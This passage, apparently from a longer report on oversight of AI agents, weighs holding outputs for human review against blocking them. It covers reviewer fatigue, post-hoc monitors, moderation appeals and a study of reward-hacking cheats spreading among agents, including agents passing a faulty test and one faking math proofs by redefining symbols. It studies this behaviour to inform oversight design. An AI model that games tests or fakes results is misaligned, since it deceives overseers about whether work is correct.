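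Quarantine is easiest to see in AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support agent that decides to cancel an order. Instead of canceling it, the software records a request for approval and saves the state of the task. A person approves or rejects the action, and the agent continues from the same point, even if the decision comes much later. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to treat a review that times out as a rejection. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* also cancels a risky action if nobody approves it in time.

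OpenAI can also delay an answer to run more checks if a user may be violating its policies. It then either releases the answer or stops the request before the user sees any of it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, these checks are automated for biology and cybersecurity requests, so no person has to read the answer.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may also put an account on hold, temporarily limiting a customer's access while it reviews suspicious activity. A customer who can't wait out the seven-day period can ask support to restore access sooner. If OpenAI is highly confident that an individual user of a customer's product broke the rules, it blocks that user's identifier and currently has no way to unblock it.

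A hold can prevent an action only if it comes before the agent acts. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions, but it runs in the background. The agent may already have deleted a file by the time the monitor flags the deletion, and stopping the conversation then doesn't restore the file.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The monitor in the previous section's example flagged 10,095 exchanges a day, of which 95 were harmful. If a person spends three minutes on each, the reviews take

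10,095 × 3 / 60 ≈ 505 hours

a day, or about 72 people reviewing for seven hours each. To cover weekends, the company would need about 101 people working five days a week. Each reviewer would read about 140 exchanges a day and find one or two harmful ones. With the automated second check from the same example, only 293 exchanges would need review, which is less than 15 hours of work.

If the company has only 60 reviewers on duty, they can clear 8,400 exchanges a day, and the backlog grows by 1,695 a day. After a month, a newly flagged answer waits about six days. Most users will have given up by then, so holding the answer has the same effect on them as blocking it.

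A deadline would limit the wait, but about 17% of the exchanges would reach it before anyone had read them. Releasing these automatically would let out about 16 harmful exchanges every day without review, while deleting them would lose about 1,680 harmless ones. An attacker could make either problem worse by flooding the queue with suspicious requests.

The value of holding an item, leaving out the reviewers' pay, is roughly

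V = (1 − p)·r·d·B − p·m·H

where p is the probability that the item is harmful, r is the share of harmless items that reviewers release, d is the share of the benefit that remains after the wait, and m is the share of harmful items that reviewers release by mistake. Take B = 1, H = 100 and p = 0.9%, as in the monitoring example. If reviewers release 95% of harmless items and 10% of harmful ones, and the wait costs half the benefit, V is about 0.38. That is better than blocking, which is worth 0, but the advantage disappears if reviewers miss half of the harmful items.

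Under the same assumptions, sending the request to a weaker model is worth about 0.7, and the user doesn't have to wait. Holding is therefore hard to justify for ordinary chat answers. It makes more sense for an action that has no weaker version, such as deleting a database, particularly if someone who knows the agent's task is available to judge it.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Missing half of the harmful items is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier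 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also published these figures to explain why it was making automated approval the default. Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where one group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions it saw (40%).

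In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyzed. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session.

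Asking for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that someone who gets five requests will read them more carefully than someone who gets 300. Its results come from modeling, not tests on people, but they fit the decline Anthropic measured. Attackers could also deliberately tire reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind research cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

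In Claude Code, a classifier now decides whether to allow each action, which saves most of the user's attention for difficult cases. The software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Deletion, reduced distribution and appeals on social media

No published experiment seems to compare holding AI outputs with blocking them. The closest large-scale evidence comes from social media companies, which delete some posts, limit the reach of others and let users appeal.

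The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge platforms' content moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

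People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so these figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole. The totals may also hide large differences between platforms. In the data examined by *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Pinterest reported about two moderation decisions per monthly user and X about one per 300 users.

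A platform can restore a deleted post only if it has kept a copy, so a deletion that users can appeal works much like a quarantine. Unlike a quarantine, an appeals process can also reveal harmful posts that the classifier missed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed.

AI companies publish some appeal figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. Anthropic overturned about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. The increase could mean that a larger share of bans were mistaken or that Anthropic judged appeals more generously.

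In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) compared deleting Facebook comments with hiding them. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who kept the default settings. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. They analyzed 412 million comments and compared those just above each threshold with those just below, which should be almost identical apart from the treatment.

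Deletion reduced later rule-breaking. In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than users just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less. Hiding had no significant effect on anyone's behavior.

The warning may account for some of the difference. Hiding also applied to milder comments. It could still have protected readers, but the study did not measure this.

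Reddit uses "quarantine" differently. A quarantined community stays open, but Reddit puts a warning page in front of it and removes it from search results and recommendations. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two large communities for six months before and after they were quarantined. The number of new members fell by 79.5% in one and 58% in the other, but existing members used about as much misogynistic or racist language as before.

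Appeals should carry over to AI fairly well, since a user who learns that a company blocked a harmless request can report the mistake. The effect of deletion on later behavior is less likely to, because a block may discourage a user from trying again but doesn't change the model unless the developer trains on the result. Reduced distribution has almost no equivalent when an answer has only one reader, but it matters more when many AI agents share their work.

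### Should other agents see rejected work?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads among them. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

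The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

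The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since in another experiment 44% of agents working alone cheated without seeing any cheat, after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. The reviewer experiment had no comparison group whose record left out the rejected cheat, so we can't tell how much seeing that cheat contributed. The comparison between agents that saw an unlabeled cheat and agents with an empty record is clearer evidence that exposure matters, because neither group read that statement about passing the visible tests.

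In Vaid's experiments, a rejected cheat was labeled but not withheld, so other agents could still copy the method. Under quarantine, it would go into a store that only reviewers could open. Vaid did not test this, but one result suggests that it could help. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

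Agents can also learn about a problem without seeing the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a teammate's chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. But 82% still cheated after the warning if the record labeled the cheat as accepted. A hold should therefore begin before other agents can see the work or learn that the system has accepted it.

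The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar failure in a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs in the library. Holding new proofs for a stricter check could have kept the fraudulent ones out.

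The danger depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, so rejected work of other kinds may spread less easily.

### The cost of keeping harmful material

If the company in the staffing example kept its flagged exchanges for 30 days, it would hold about 303,000. About 2,850 would be harmful, and reviewers would have labeled many of those, making them easier for a thief to find. The other 300,000 would be private conversations of users who had done nothing wrong.

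Companies can limit who sees flagged material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who work in secure systems with restricted access to user data. They can dismiss a flag, escalate the case or ban the account, and OpenAI may contact the police if it finds an imminent and credible threat. But reviewers often need the surrounding conversation to judge what a user meant, so the company can't protect privacy by showing them only the flagged sentence.

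Storing less makes mistakes harder to reverse. When OpenAI pauses an agent's conversation, the user can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that if the customer has chosen zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store the content, the company can't give details and the user can't resume the conversation. A hospital might reasonably accept this to protect patient records, but it would have to restart any task that the monitor stopped by mistake.
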